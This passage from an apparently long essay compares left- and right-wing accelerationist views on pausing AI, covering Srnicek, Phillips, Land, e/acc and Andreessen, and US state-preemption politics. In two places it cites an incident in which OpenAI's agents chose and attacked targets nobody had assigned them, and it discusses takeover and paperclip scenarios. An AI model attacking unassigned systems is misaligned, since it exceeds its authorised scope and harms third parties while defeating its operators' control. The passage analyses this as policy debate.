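The protests may now be widespread enough. In *The Data Center Pause We Need*, the economist Jared Bernstein and Ron Bloom, co-leader of the Obama administration's car industry task force, write that more than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, and that local moratoria are spreading from New York to Virginia, Georgia and "even Texas". If the moratoria keep spreading, Srnicek's example of an easy escape becomes less convincing and his argument for the protests becomes stronger.

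Bernstein and Bloom, who are not left-accelerationists, go further than Srnicek in thinking that a pause is justified, but they too want to use it to make a deal. Project labour agreements would set wages, benefits and work rules before construction started, and would bind every contractor on the site. Community benefits agreements would cover the places that host the buildings. Over time, more of the equipment and materials would be made in the United States. In return, the companies would get trained workers and a promise of no strikes, which matters a lot on a project with dozens of contractors and several billion dollars at stake.

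Srnicek's local bargains would cover little. His conditions concern electricity prices, grids and taxes, and a town could win all of them without affecting what the models in the data centre do or whose jobs they replace. econjared and Bloom recognise the problem and say that a deal on data centres has to be part of a wider settlement on AI safety, protection for workers and sharing the gains. A mayor cannot offer such a settlement, but a federal moratorium such as the one Sanders proposed would move the bargaining to the level of government where those questions are decided. It would also rule out building in Texas instead, so Srnicek's reason for thinking that state bans are futile does not apply to it, though his doubts about whether such a measure could pass presumably do.

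Srnicek's bargaining strategy also depends on campaigners who want the moratorium for its own sake and who would probably be disappointed by the terms he would accept. A company has reason to make concessions if it believes that residents might really block the project. If everyone involved regarded the protest as an opening offer, the company could wait rather than concede.

### What Srnicek wants instead

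Srnicek offered two principles for the left. The first is to avoid a massive concentration of power, profit and resources. The second is to make sure that employers' use of AI doesn't harm workers, and ideally benefits them.

Most of his proposals on concentration aim to keep alternatives available. He supports open-weight models, which he calls open source, because customers could switch to them if the leading companies raised their prices. Running a large one is still expensive, since the most advanced need a cluster of specialised chips, but their existence limits what anyone else can charge. He also wants open standards for the software that connects models to other programs. His example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and then handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. He considers the handover a good sign but no guarantee that any successor to the protocol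 will be open too.

Srnicek also proposes data portability, a right for users to move their information from one service to another, though he calls this proposal insular. Social media companies built profiles of people to show them advertisements. An AI company can build a more detailed profile from the questions people ask about their health, travel and work, and then use it to shape the advice it gives them. Srnicek finds this more worrying than social media. People will also find it hard to leave an assistant that holds years of their history unless they can take that history with them. He explains the principle to his students using the example of British telephone networks, where a customer of one provider can call a customer of another without paying extra.

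He wants countries to have a shared repository of open models and tools, so that governments do not have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. He thinks this choice is dangerous because it adds to an AI race and the wider rivalry between the two powers, and he sees some of the conditions that preceded earlier major wars building up again. His position therefore differs somewhat from that of people who want to accelerate AI to beat China. He is also doubtful about Europe's attempts to compete at the frontier. He said Europe might spend $200 billion on a model that led every benchmark and find three months later that everyone had moved on to another.

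Srnicek expects a struggle inside companies over surveillance. He cited a news report that Meta was recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and eye movements, and said this was exactly the sort of data a company would need to train AI agents to replace them. He still wants people to work less and to have a social system that provides them with the means to live. The host joked that the government should cut the working week by whatever productivity gain an AI company's chief executive promised, so that a 20% gain would mean a day off. Srnicek agreed that such ideas belonged in the debate. The same principle is behind the shorter week in *Inventing the Future*.

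The demands of 2015 have therefore survived better than the manifesto's ambition to take over production, finance and logistics. In the interview he wants open standards, portable data, workplace bargaining and a better welfare state, but he does not propose public ownership of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Liberals could support nearly all of this, except perhaps his doubts about wage labour.

Srnicek's other recent work is mainly analysis. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, a review of his book *Silicon Empires*, says the book does not directly answer whether AI will displace hundreds of millions of workers or whether the United States or China will win the race to general AI. The book offers what Srnicek calls "a map of the terrain in which we must fight". According to the notes for Extrapolate, he expects work to involve more surveillance, insecurity and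 exploitation unless politics changes, but does not expect all jobs to disappear. The notes describe the main question as who owns the systems and how states choose to use them.

He is also less hurried than many people who call for a pause. He acknowledged that AI had improved very quickly in the months before the interview, especially at programming, but he expects it to spread through the economy more slowly than talk of a "permanent underclass" implies. That phrase refers to a fear, common in Silicon Valley, that people who do not get rich from AI soon will never have another chance. Srnicek thinks the left should ask how to prevent such a class from forming. If he is right about the pace, unions and legislators have some time to act without anyone stopping the research. Otherwise, his programme has the same timing problem as *Inventing the Future*.

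### Takeover, misuse and open models

Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that AI safety had put him off for a long time because he disliked the politics and style of the people associated with it. He now separates two kinds of danger they discuss.

He is not very worried about superhuman AI taking over the world. His example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He said these fears rest on assumptions about general AI that are unlikely to hold in practice, but he did not say which assumptions.

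He takes misuse much more seriously. He finds it "incredibly possible" that people will use AI to attack critical infrastructure or to create biological weapons that could kill entire groups of people and potentially threaten humanity. He said society cannot leave such risks to the goodwill of someone like Amodei, and that they need proper international supervision. He admitted such supervision was far from being considered, but called it "absolutely essential".

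This is hard to reconcile with what he said about bans. A ban and a system of international supervision face the same obstacle: rival states would have to agree and then check on each other. Srnicek treats that obstacle as a reason to drop the idea of a ban but to push harder for supervision. A possible defence is that supervision requires states to give up less than a ban does, and that even bitter rivals have a common interest in keeping a new virus out of the hands of a small group of terrorists. But he did not make that argument, and supporters of a ban could reply that rivals also have a common interest in avoiding uncontrollable AI.

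The distinction between takeover and misuse also omits incidents that are neither. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, but they were not taking over the world. A person could share all of Srnicek's doubts about the paperclip scenario and still want rules for incidents like this.

His hardest problem is open-weight models. He wants them because they limit the power of a few companies, but he thinks it would be "wild" if everybody had a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos on their phone, because of what they could do to computer security. He also expects the biological risks to become prominent within a year or two. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its customers and cut them off. Once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. This makes open models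 useful against monopoly but hard to supervise.

Srnicek said that he had no easy answer and that the subject was outside his research, but that widely available models with such capabilities would need "quite significant regulation". The obvious form of regulation would be a licence for publishing a model's parameters. Models below some level of capability could then still be released openly. But the best models would stay with the companies that could afford to keep them closed, and Srnicek's two principles give no way to decide how much concentration of power to accept in return for safety. Public laboratories might ease the conflict, since a state could keep a dangerous model closed without leaving it to a private company. Public laboratories would also be much closer to the manifesto than anything he proposed in the interview.

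### Phillips's defence of the people who warn about AI

Leigh Phillips belongs to a similar socialist tradition. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), he and Michal Rozworski argued that planning can work because companies such as Walmart and Amazon already plan their internal affairs on an enormous scale. In March 2025 he wrote an essay for the Guardian on the left's lost technological ambition. By September 2026 he was criticising the left for refusing to believe that AI could be dangerous.

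Enthusiasm for technology is compatible with alarm about AI, because someone who thinks that technology can transform society has more reason to take its dangers seriously than someone who thinks AI is a gimmick. In the 2026 article, Phillips argues mostly against people who deny that AI is powerful, and they are at least as far from left-accelerationism as he is.

Their central idea is "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In this view, an AI company benefits when people say its product could end the world, because this implies the product is extraordinarily capable. Phillips names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), as the leading advocates of this view. He also quotes the British socialist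 Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game that the industry had played for more than a decade.

Phillips concedes that the suspicion is understandable. Silicon Valley has oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and people have predicted disaster from overpopulation, the Y2K bug, self-replicating nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider. But he argues that the fable of the boy who cried wolf teaches that false alarms make people slow to respond to a real one, not that wolves don't exist, so people should look at the evidence each time.

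This works as a reply to Seymour, because a company's motive to exaggerate a danger doesn't show whether the danger exists. Phillips could have made more of one of his examples, the Y2K bug. Programmers spent years fixing it before the date arrived, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was false. But the fable can't show that AI is dangerous. Phillips needs evidence about AI for that, and he draws on three kinds.

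The first is the behaviour of AI agents in the 2026 incidents, and the second is testimony from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, which is enough to rebut the claim that the warnings are all publicity. It is weaker evidence that he is right, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check.

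The third kind comes from people outside the industry. Phillips cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has turned its attention to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Neither has AI models to sell, so the criti-hype theory does not easily explain their warnings. Bailey, at least, is warning about something much smaller than extinction. Phillips accepts this, and writes that people need not find extinction especially plausible to conclude that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow. This is his most defensible claim, and it is close to Srnicek's position on misuse.

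It also helps answer a question from the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, whom Phillips quotes among the doubters. Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone, and whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret laboratory and make a deadly virus. He was right to ask for a mechanism, but if a group of people with a capable model takes the robot's place, his example becomes one of the two dangers that Srnicek finds most believable.

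Phillips begins with the Sanders and Casar bill and treats it as a serious response to real events. His argument about wolves would support the whole bill, only its pause on advanced research, or a different set of rules, so it should not count as an endorsement of a permanent ban. The clearest indication of a policy is in a photo caption in the original Jacobin version of the article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). According to the caption, the urgent question is how labour power and state regulation can form a "pincer movement" against the dangers of AI, and the left should do this without demonising whistleblowers as "tech bros" or blue-collar workers as class traitors. Magazine editors often write captions, so the phrase may not be Phillips's own.

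### Where Srnicek and Phillips agree and differ

Unlike much of the left, Srnicek and Phillips both think AI is powerful enough to need a policy. They also think public authorities must restrain AI companies. Neither argues that faster AI development is good in itself, and neither wants conditions to get worse to bring on a revolution. Srnicek's remaining left-accelerationism is mostly the belief that people should use advanced technology to work less and should not leave it to its present owners.

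Srnicek and Phillips differ most on whose warnings to believe. Srnicek sets aside the fear of an AI takeover and worries about what people will do with AI. Phillips asks readers to listen to whistleblowers such as Coxon, whose main fear is of companies racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Supervising dangerous uses might address Srnicek's concerns while letting most research continue, but it would not address Coxon's, because the danger he describes comes from building the system at all. Srnicek could therefore accept nearly everything in Phillips's article about hype and still see no need for a ban.

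The two also approach organised labour differently. Srnicek talks about employees whose companies want to monitor or replace them, while the caption to Phillips's article is about builders, whose interests can be quite different. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides of the campaigns against data centres. An office worker may expect a data centre to take her job, while it gives an electrician a year or more of well-paid work. According to econjared and Bloom, some construction unions and trade groups are threatening to withhold support from candidates who oppose the projects.

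A moratorium forces those workers to choose a side, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants unions to help regulate AI. Srnicek's approach to the protests would partly avoid this, because a data centre built on negotiated terms still needs people to build it. Jacobin suggests that public opposition has left the construction unions well placed to make demands about safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. They could make these demands for other workers too, but they would have to be willing to risk their own jobs for office workers, and the companies could try to buy them off with better wages.

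## The right-wing accelerationist argument against restraint

Srnicek rejects a ban on AI mainly because he doubts that rival companies and states would agree to one. Right-wing accelerationists would object even to a ban that all of them accepted, because they do not think any political authority should decide how fast AI develops. Their reasons differ a lot. Nick Land thinks nobody controls the process and that controlling it was never the goal. The founders of e/acc appeal to physics and evolution. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more familiar case based on free markets, economic growth and the lives AI could save.

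### Nick Land and the process nobody controls

Land presented an early version of his view in a 1994 talk, "Meltdown", which opened with the claim that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity", according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Epoch Magazine explains this as the point at which markets, machinery and intelligence merge so closely that capitalism seems to run itself. Land increasingly treated trade, empires and laws, which historians usually use to explain capitalism, as surface effects of this underlying process.

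The argument is easier to follow in a later essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017), which starts from two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature about the same, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry have reinforced each other in this way since the start of the modern age. AI companies are a current example. They sell access to a model, spend the money on chips, train a better model and sell that.

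In this view, politics corrects capitalism as a thermostat corrects temperature. Land calls capitalism without these corrections "uncompensated", and thinks that this is what capitalism really is. In e-flux, Alex Williams describes the view as holding that politics and morality only block capital, which can eventually discard human beings as "mere drag". Land does not claim that the process is good for people. He calls it "inherently nihilistic" because it grows only in order to grow, and he writes that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

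Land's best argument against a pause is that acceleration keeps shortening the time people have to notice a problem, argue about it and agree on a rule. By the time the public starts discussing whether to slow down, he thinks it is probably too late: "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." He would expect legislators to keep proposing pauses after the chance to act has passed.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause and did not get it, and the models they worried about were soon out of date. But a pause can be slow to arrange without being impossible. The loop depends on factories, power stations and companies with known addresses, and governments can already interrupt parts of it, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic's models. Land has shown at most that governments need to prepare for a pause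 so that they can act quickly when they decide to.

Land also dismisses the left-wing alternative too easily. He says that Williams and Srnicek drew a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration, because anything that reliably feeds acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If so, a socialist state that developed technology faster than any market would count as capital too. This wins the argument by definition, without showing what a publicly owned AI laboratory could do. Land was more perceptive about the movement itself when he wrote in 2017 that left-accelerationism had turned back into "traditional socialist politics", which fairly describes much of what Srnicek now proposes.

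The bigger problem is that Land's argument gives most people no reason to oppose a pause. If nobody can stop the process, opposing a pause is as pointless as demanding one. If somebody can, anyone who wants to remain more than a temporary host has good reason to try. Spike Art Magazine suggests that what Land predicted has in some sense already arrived, as weak labour protection and a slow erosion of human intellect rather than a sudden singularity. That version is much less mysterious, because governments wrote the labour laws and can rewrite them.

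### The e/acc argument from physics

E/acc is more cheerful. Its best-known founder is the physicist and entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his name. The New Atlantis reports an informal Twitter poll in which the movement's supporters split about evenly between left and right, so the label "right-wing" needs some care. E/acc belongs with right-wing accelerationism because its founders want markets to determine what happens to new technology, with as little political direction as possible.

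They set out their reasoning in a list of points that Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July. The argument of Beff Jezos and bayeslord goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture and use more of that energy, a process called dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless). "Favours" here means "makes more probable".
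3. Life replicates because more copies use up energy faster. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it helps a living thing find resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Competition works best when it has plenty of variety to select from, and central control reduces variety.
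6. People should therefore help the process to go faster and let the market find uses for each new technology.

The first two steps rest on work by the physicist Jeremy England. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through his mathematics and concludes that it is correct but cannot support the claims e/acc bases on it.

England began with a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. When billiard balls roll to a stop, their energy passes into the cloth as heat. The laws of physics allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth return the heat and set the balls rolling again, but the chance is absurdly small. In the simplest case Crooks's relation says:

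P(reverse) ÷ P(forward) = e⁻ˢ

Here S is the entropy the forward process produces by releasing heat into its surroundings, in units that make it a pure number. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards.

England used an extended form of this relation to compare two states that a system might reach from the same starting point. According to the LessWrong essay, four things make one of them more likely, if everything else is equal:

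- it is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state in which no useful energy flows remain;
- the process leading to it is easier to reverse, which generally means that it is simpler;
- the system dissipates more energy on the way there;
- the amount it dissipates varies little between the possible routes.

Only the third item supports e/acc. The first usually counts against life, since a living tree is further from equilibrium than a rotten one. To know which effect is larger, a scientist would have to study the chemistry of the particular system, which the general principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Mercury has no life, yet it absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does.

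The theory also applies only to systems that receive useful energy from outside. The Earth gets such energy from the sun, but as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no outside source, so England's equation cannot show where the universe is heading. Life is also not very good at producing entropy. A colony of bacteria doubling every 20 minutes would need 223 generations, or about three days, to match the entropy of all the stars, and by then it would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Throwing the bacteria's food into a black hole would produce more entropy.

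Even if the physics were right, step 6 would not follow, because the fact that an outcome is likely is not a reason to want it. A large share of all children once died of natural causes, and people were right to fight this. A reader of the *Notes* makes the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return useful nutrients to the soil.

Jezos and bayeslord switch terms in the *Notes*, which makes the step from physics to values look shorter than it is. Near the start, they say the favoured futures are those that convert free energy into entropy. Near the end, where they urge people to follow the "will of the universe", they say the favoured civilisations convert it into "utility". The physics concerns entropy, but people care about something closer to utility, and a process can produce plenty of entropy and very little utility, as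 a forest fire does.

One way e/acc supporters can repair the argument is to say that resistance is useless. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this is how they respond to the objection. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) likewise accuses the movement of presenting a technological imperative as inevitable. But if resistance were useless, regulators could do no harm, and e/acc would have no reason to campaign against them.

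A better repair is to add a value openly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Jezos considers a world with less consciousness worse than one with more, and therefore does not accept an AI that kills everyone. This makes the argument coherent, but it now relies mostly on the value and hardly at all on the physics. It also depends heavily on whether future machines would be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord think that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence is large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" minds would lose the competition. They give no evidence for either claim. The LessWrong post replies that the best replicator might turn out to be a mindless maker of paperclips.

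The *Notes* make their more serious argument against a pause in step 5, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators see only part of what is happening and rely on simple models of a complicated economy, and that top-down control fails badly when the people in charge are corrupt or poorly informed. They also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By this reasoning, requiring everyone to develop AI in the same approved way would prevent anyone from finding a better one.

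This is a strong objection to a regulator who claims to know which AI projects will succeed. It works less well against a temporary halt, which a government can impose because it does not know enough to predict what will happen. In addition, Fisher's theorem is about reproduction, and the AI systems that spread fastest are not necessarily good for people.

The main reply is that an AI that escaped its operators' control, or helped someone make a virus, would harm people who had taken no part in the experiment. A city can find its good restaurants partly by letting bad ones close, because one bad restaurant does not bankrupt the others. But if a single AI failure could be irreversible, more variety means more chances for it to happen. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that one centrally approved AI would be the most dangerous experiment of all. That is a good reason to oppose a state monopoly,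 but not to oppose a pause that also applied to the state's laboratories.

### Andreessen's case for growth

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He hasn't disowned it since, and the firm reposted a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), on 1 January 2026. In the manifesto, according to Genetic Literacy Project, he says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In a June 2023 essay, as summarised by Fortune (2023), he argued that businesses should build AI as fast and aggressively as they wish, but that the largest should not be able to shape regulation in their own favour.

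Three claims support this policy. Markets discover things that planners cannot, growth solves the problems that growth creates, and delay costs lives.

The first claim comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. ChainCatcher's *a16z founder issues a declaration of technological optimism* (2023), a condensed version of the manifesto, presents his claim that the people closest to a purchase know what they need and what they would pay for it, that prices pass this knowledge along, and that a central planner never has it. By this argument, no official can know what the public would lose from a pause. A regulator weighing the drawbacks and benefits of the internet in its early years would have had to guess at uses that nobody had invented.

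Hayek's point is a good one, and left-accelerationists who want to plan an economy still have to answer it. But in a market, customers discipline companies by no longer buying what they don't like, and the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model was used. The model's price then contains no information about the harm, so it is no better a guide to the right amount of caution than a planner's judgment. Liability law could supply some of the missing information if the company were still solvent afterwards.

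Andreessen's second claim is that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or earlier technology caused it. He cites heating as the solution to cold and vaccines as the solution to pandemics, and he expects nuclear power to provide abundant energy without carbon emissions. He also thinks societies that stop growing start fighting over what they already have. On this view, a pause is itself dangerous because it delays the tools that would fix the problems AI causes.

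History gives him a good deal of support, but some problems required restraint as well as invention. Chemists developed substitutes for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, but governments also signed a treaty to phase those gases out. Solutions also have to arrive in time. Societies lived with coal smoke for generations before they had cleaner alternatives, and they could do so because the smoke did not kill everyone. Genetic Literacy Project criticizes the manifesto for listing beliefs instead of giving evidence, which seems right about this claim in particular, because "any problem" includes problems that nobody has met yet.

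404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that Andreessen is attacking a strawman, since most of his critics like technology. A person can want heating, vaccines and current chatbots and still want companies to wait before building the next generation.

### Whether delay costs lives

Andreessen's most emotive claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He writes that allowing deaths that AI would have prevented "is a form of murder", and gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime as causes of death that AI could fix. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces this passage. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) also quotes his claim that medicine is still in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

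Despite their rhetoric, right-wing accelerationists have a sound argument against a pause. If AI will one day cure a disease, and a pause postpones the cure by a year, the people who die of the disease in that year die because of the pause. Anyone who proposes to slow AI should count these deaths, which politicians will find easy to ignore because nobody will ever know the victims' names.

The word "murder" is much harder to defend. Murder requires an intent to kill, and a legislator who votes for a pause intends to prevent deaths, though they may be mistaken about how. If preventing a life-saving AI is murder, the accusation also covers others Andreessen does not mean to accuse, such as a company that uses its chips to improve advertising when it could have used them for medical research.

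In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) replies by asking who actually wants to slow down medical AI, and also asks about the lives AI could end. The first question works against a general accusation, but its force depends on the measure proposed. Under the 2023 letter, hospitals and drug companies could have kept using every existing model. A ban on new data centres would be more likely to delay medical uses, because researchers need computing power too. Andreessen could also say that the models that will transform medicine are the frontier models a pause would stop.

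Meyer's second question matters more, because it shows that the argument needs numbers from both sides. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so that delaying it by one year would result in a million more deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so the pause would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. If Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% were right, the pause would only need to remove one eight-hundredth of the risk to save as many lives as it lost.

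These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, the million people would die for no benefit. Still, the calculation shows that the disagreement is about how dangerous it is to proceed. Andreessen can count only the deaths from delay because he puts that danger at about zero.

He had explained why in the June essay, published by a16z under the title "Why AI Will Save the World". He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error". AI is mathematics and code, he writes, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and fight, but AI did not evolve. He complains that people who predict disaster never say what would prove them wrong.

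Andreessen's complaint that his opponents' claims can't be tested is fair, but it applies to him too. He describes AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". The claim of control can be tested, and it failed in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents chose targets that nobody had given them. They didn't need to be alive to do so. The incident makes his comparison of AI to a toaster hard to defend, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

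Andreessen has another argument, which would apply even if the danger were real. He concedes that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. But in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces, he says a ban could not prevent this, because AI is "math and code" that anybody can get, not a rare material like plutonium. This is right about models that anyone can already download, but mostly wrong about the next frontier model, because training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are physical objects that a government can count.

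### Three futures for human beings

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and he lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. But Land thought that people worked for the machine, and only for the time being, whereas Andreessen insists in the ChainCatcher version of the manifesto that the machine works for people and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

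Land's and Andreessen's predictions are just as far apart. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" (quoted in d'Ancona, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). Andreessen thinks the world's population can easily grow to 50 billion, and then much further as people settle other planets (Jones, 2023). He admits that machines take some choices away from people, but calls this "more than offset by the freedom to create our lives" (Silicon Florist, *a16z releases "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, 2023).

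The e/acc founders hold a position between Land's and Andreessen's. They write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos expects that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. Unlike Land, they hope that something valuable survives the change, but they do not promise, as Andreessen does, that it will be human.

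These differences affect what could change each person's mind. Andreessen opposes a pause for the sake of human beings, so strong evidence that AI was going to displace humanity would give him a reason to support one. The displacement would matter to Jezos if the successors turned out to be unconscious. Land would not be surprised by it, and nothing he has written suggests that he would want to prevent it. The claim that accelerationists are indifferent to human extinction is therefore close to the truth about Land but false about Andreessen.

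Right-wing accelerationists also disagree about labour, mostly with the left. Andreessen argues in the a16z essay that machines lower prices, so people have money left over to buy other things, and companies hire workers to make them. He expects this new demand to create more jobs even if machines replace all existing ones. Economists accept the mechanism, but it does not guarantee good wages. If a machine can do every task for the price of a little electricity, people may still find work but earn very little. Srnicek and Williams would address this with a basic income, which Andreessen rejects because he thinks it would leave people living like animals fed by the state.

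### Left and right compared

The left column below follows the manifesto and *Inventing the Future*. The right column marks where right-wing accelerationists disagree with each other.

| | Left-accelerationism | Right-wing accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| What to accelerate | Technology, once people have freed it from the aims of private profit | Capitalism and technology together, which Land regards as the same thing |
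| Who decides the direction | The public, through institutions under collective control | Buyers, investors and competing firms; for Land, nobody |
| Role of the state | To plan the economy and support people who do not work | To leave markets free; for Land, only a brake |
| Property | Collective control of production, finance and logistics | Private ownership |
| Labour | Full automation, a shorter week and a basic income | Andreessen expects more jobs at higher wages and opposes a basic income |
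| Place of human beings | To govern themselves and outgrow their present limits | Temporary hosts (Land), one stage in the growth of intelligence (e/acc) or the beneficiaries (Andreessen) |
| Reason for rejecting a pause | It would delay useful automation and leave the same owners in charge | No political authority can, or should, set the pace |

The second row matters most for the dispute over AI. Left-accelerationists object to leaving control of technology with private owners, while right-wing accelerationists object to political control itself. Either objection can lead someone to vote against a particular pause, but changing the details of the pause would affect the two objections very differently.

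If a government halted frontier training for a year and used the time to bring the laboratories into public ownership, a left-accelerationist could welcome the halt because it would have changed who was in charge. Andreessen would consider it far worse than an ordinary pause. If the companies instead agreed among themselves to slow down and kept everything they owned, the left would object to their control as strongly as before. The right would be uneasy too, because the companies would be acting as a cartel, and Andreessen dislikes cartels as well as planners. Jezos and bayeslord would complain that the agreement reduced variety, and Land would probably expect somebody to break it.

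A left-accelerationist can therefore support strict limits on AI without giving up anything essential, as long as the public imposes them and gains some control over what happens next. A right-wing accelerationist who accepts such limits concedes that some decisions about technology belong to voters. The e/acc founders would even have governments compete as companies do. In a note at the end of their text, they like the idea of many small "network states" that would compete for members and capital, so that people could choose who governs them.

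## Right-wing accelerationism in AI policy since 2025

In US politics, right-wing accelerationists and their allies have concentrated on getting the federal government to stop states from regulating AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written many of the rules that AI companies face. Preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws, would remove those rules all at once.

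Few supporters of preemption call themselves accelerationists. Andreessen does, but trade groups cite compliance costs and President Donald Trump talks about China. A trade group might accept fairly strict federal rules if they were uniform, and someone worried about China might accept limits that also bound China. Andreessen's objection to central planning would apply to both.

Federal preemption of state AI laws fits poorly with the e/acc founders' preference for competing governments, since fifty states with different laws come closer to that than one set of national rules does. A supporter of preemption could reply that the states aren't really competing, because a company that sells its model nationwide has to obey all of their laws.

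### The moratorium the Senate rejected

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, through a clause in the budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The clause would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal law, which Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, calls "empty" preemption.

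That made the clause easy to oppose. People worried about children, jobs or the powers of the states could all reject it without agreeing on what the law should be. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that a much broader coalition had formed in support of AI regulation, but that its members agreed more easily on what they didn't want. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, also thinks the coalition held together because stopping legislation is easy to rally around. The vote fits this explanation, since nearly every Republican senator joined the Democrats. But the margin probably overstates how strongly senators opposed the clause, because some may have switched once it was clearly going to lose.

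### Preemption without a statute

After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to do so by executive action. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

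*EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws and that the commission has no authority to preempt them. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the matter.

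Lawsuits may push states to change their AI laws even before a court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had decided the suits, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice requirements. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have contributed to the change, since a state has reason to avoid an expensive legal fight with the federal government, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

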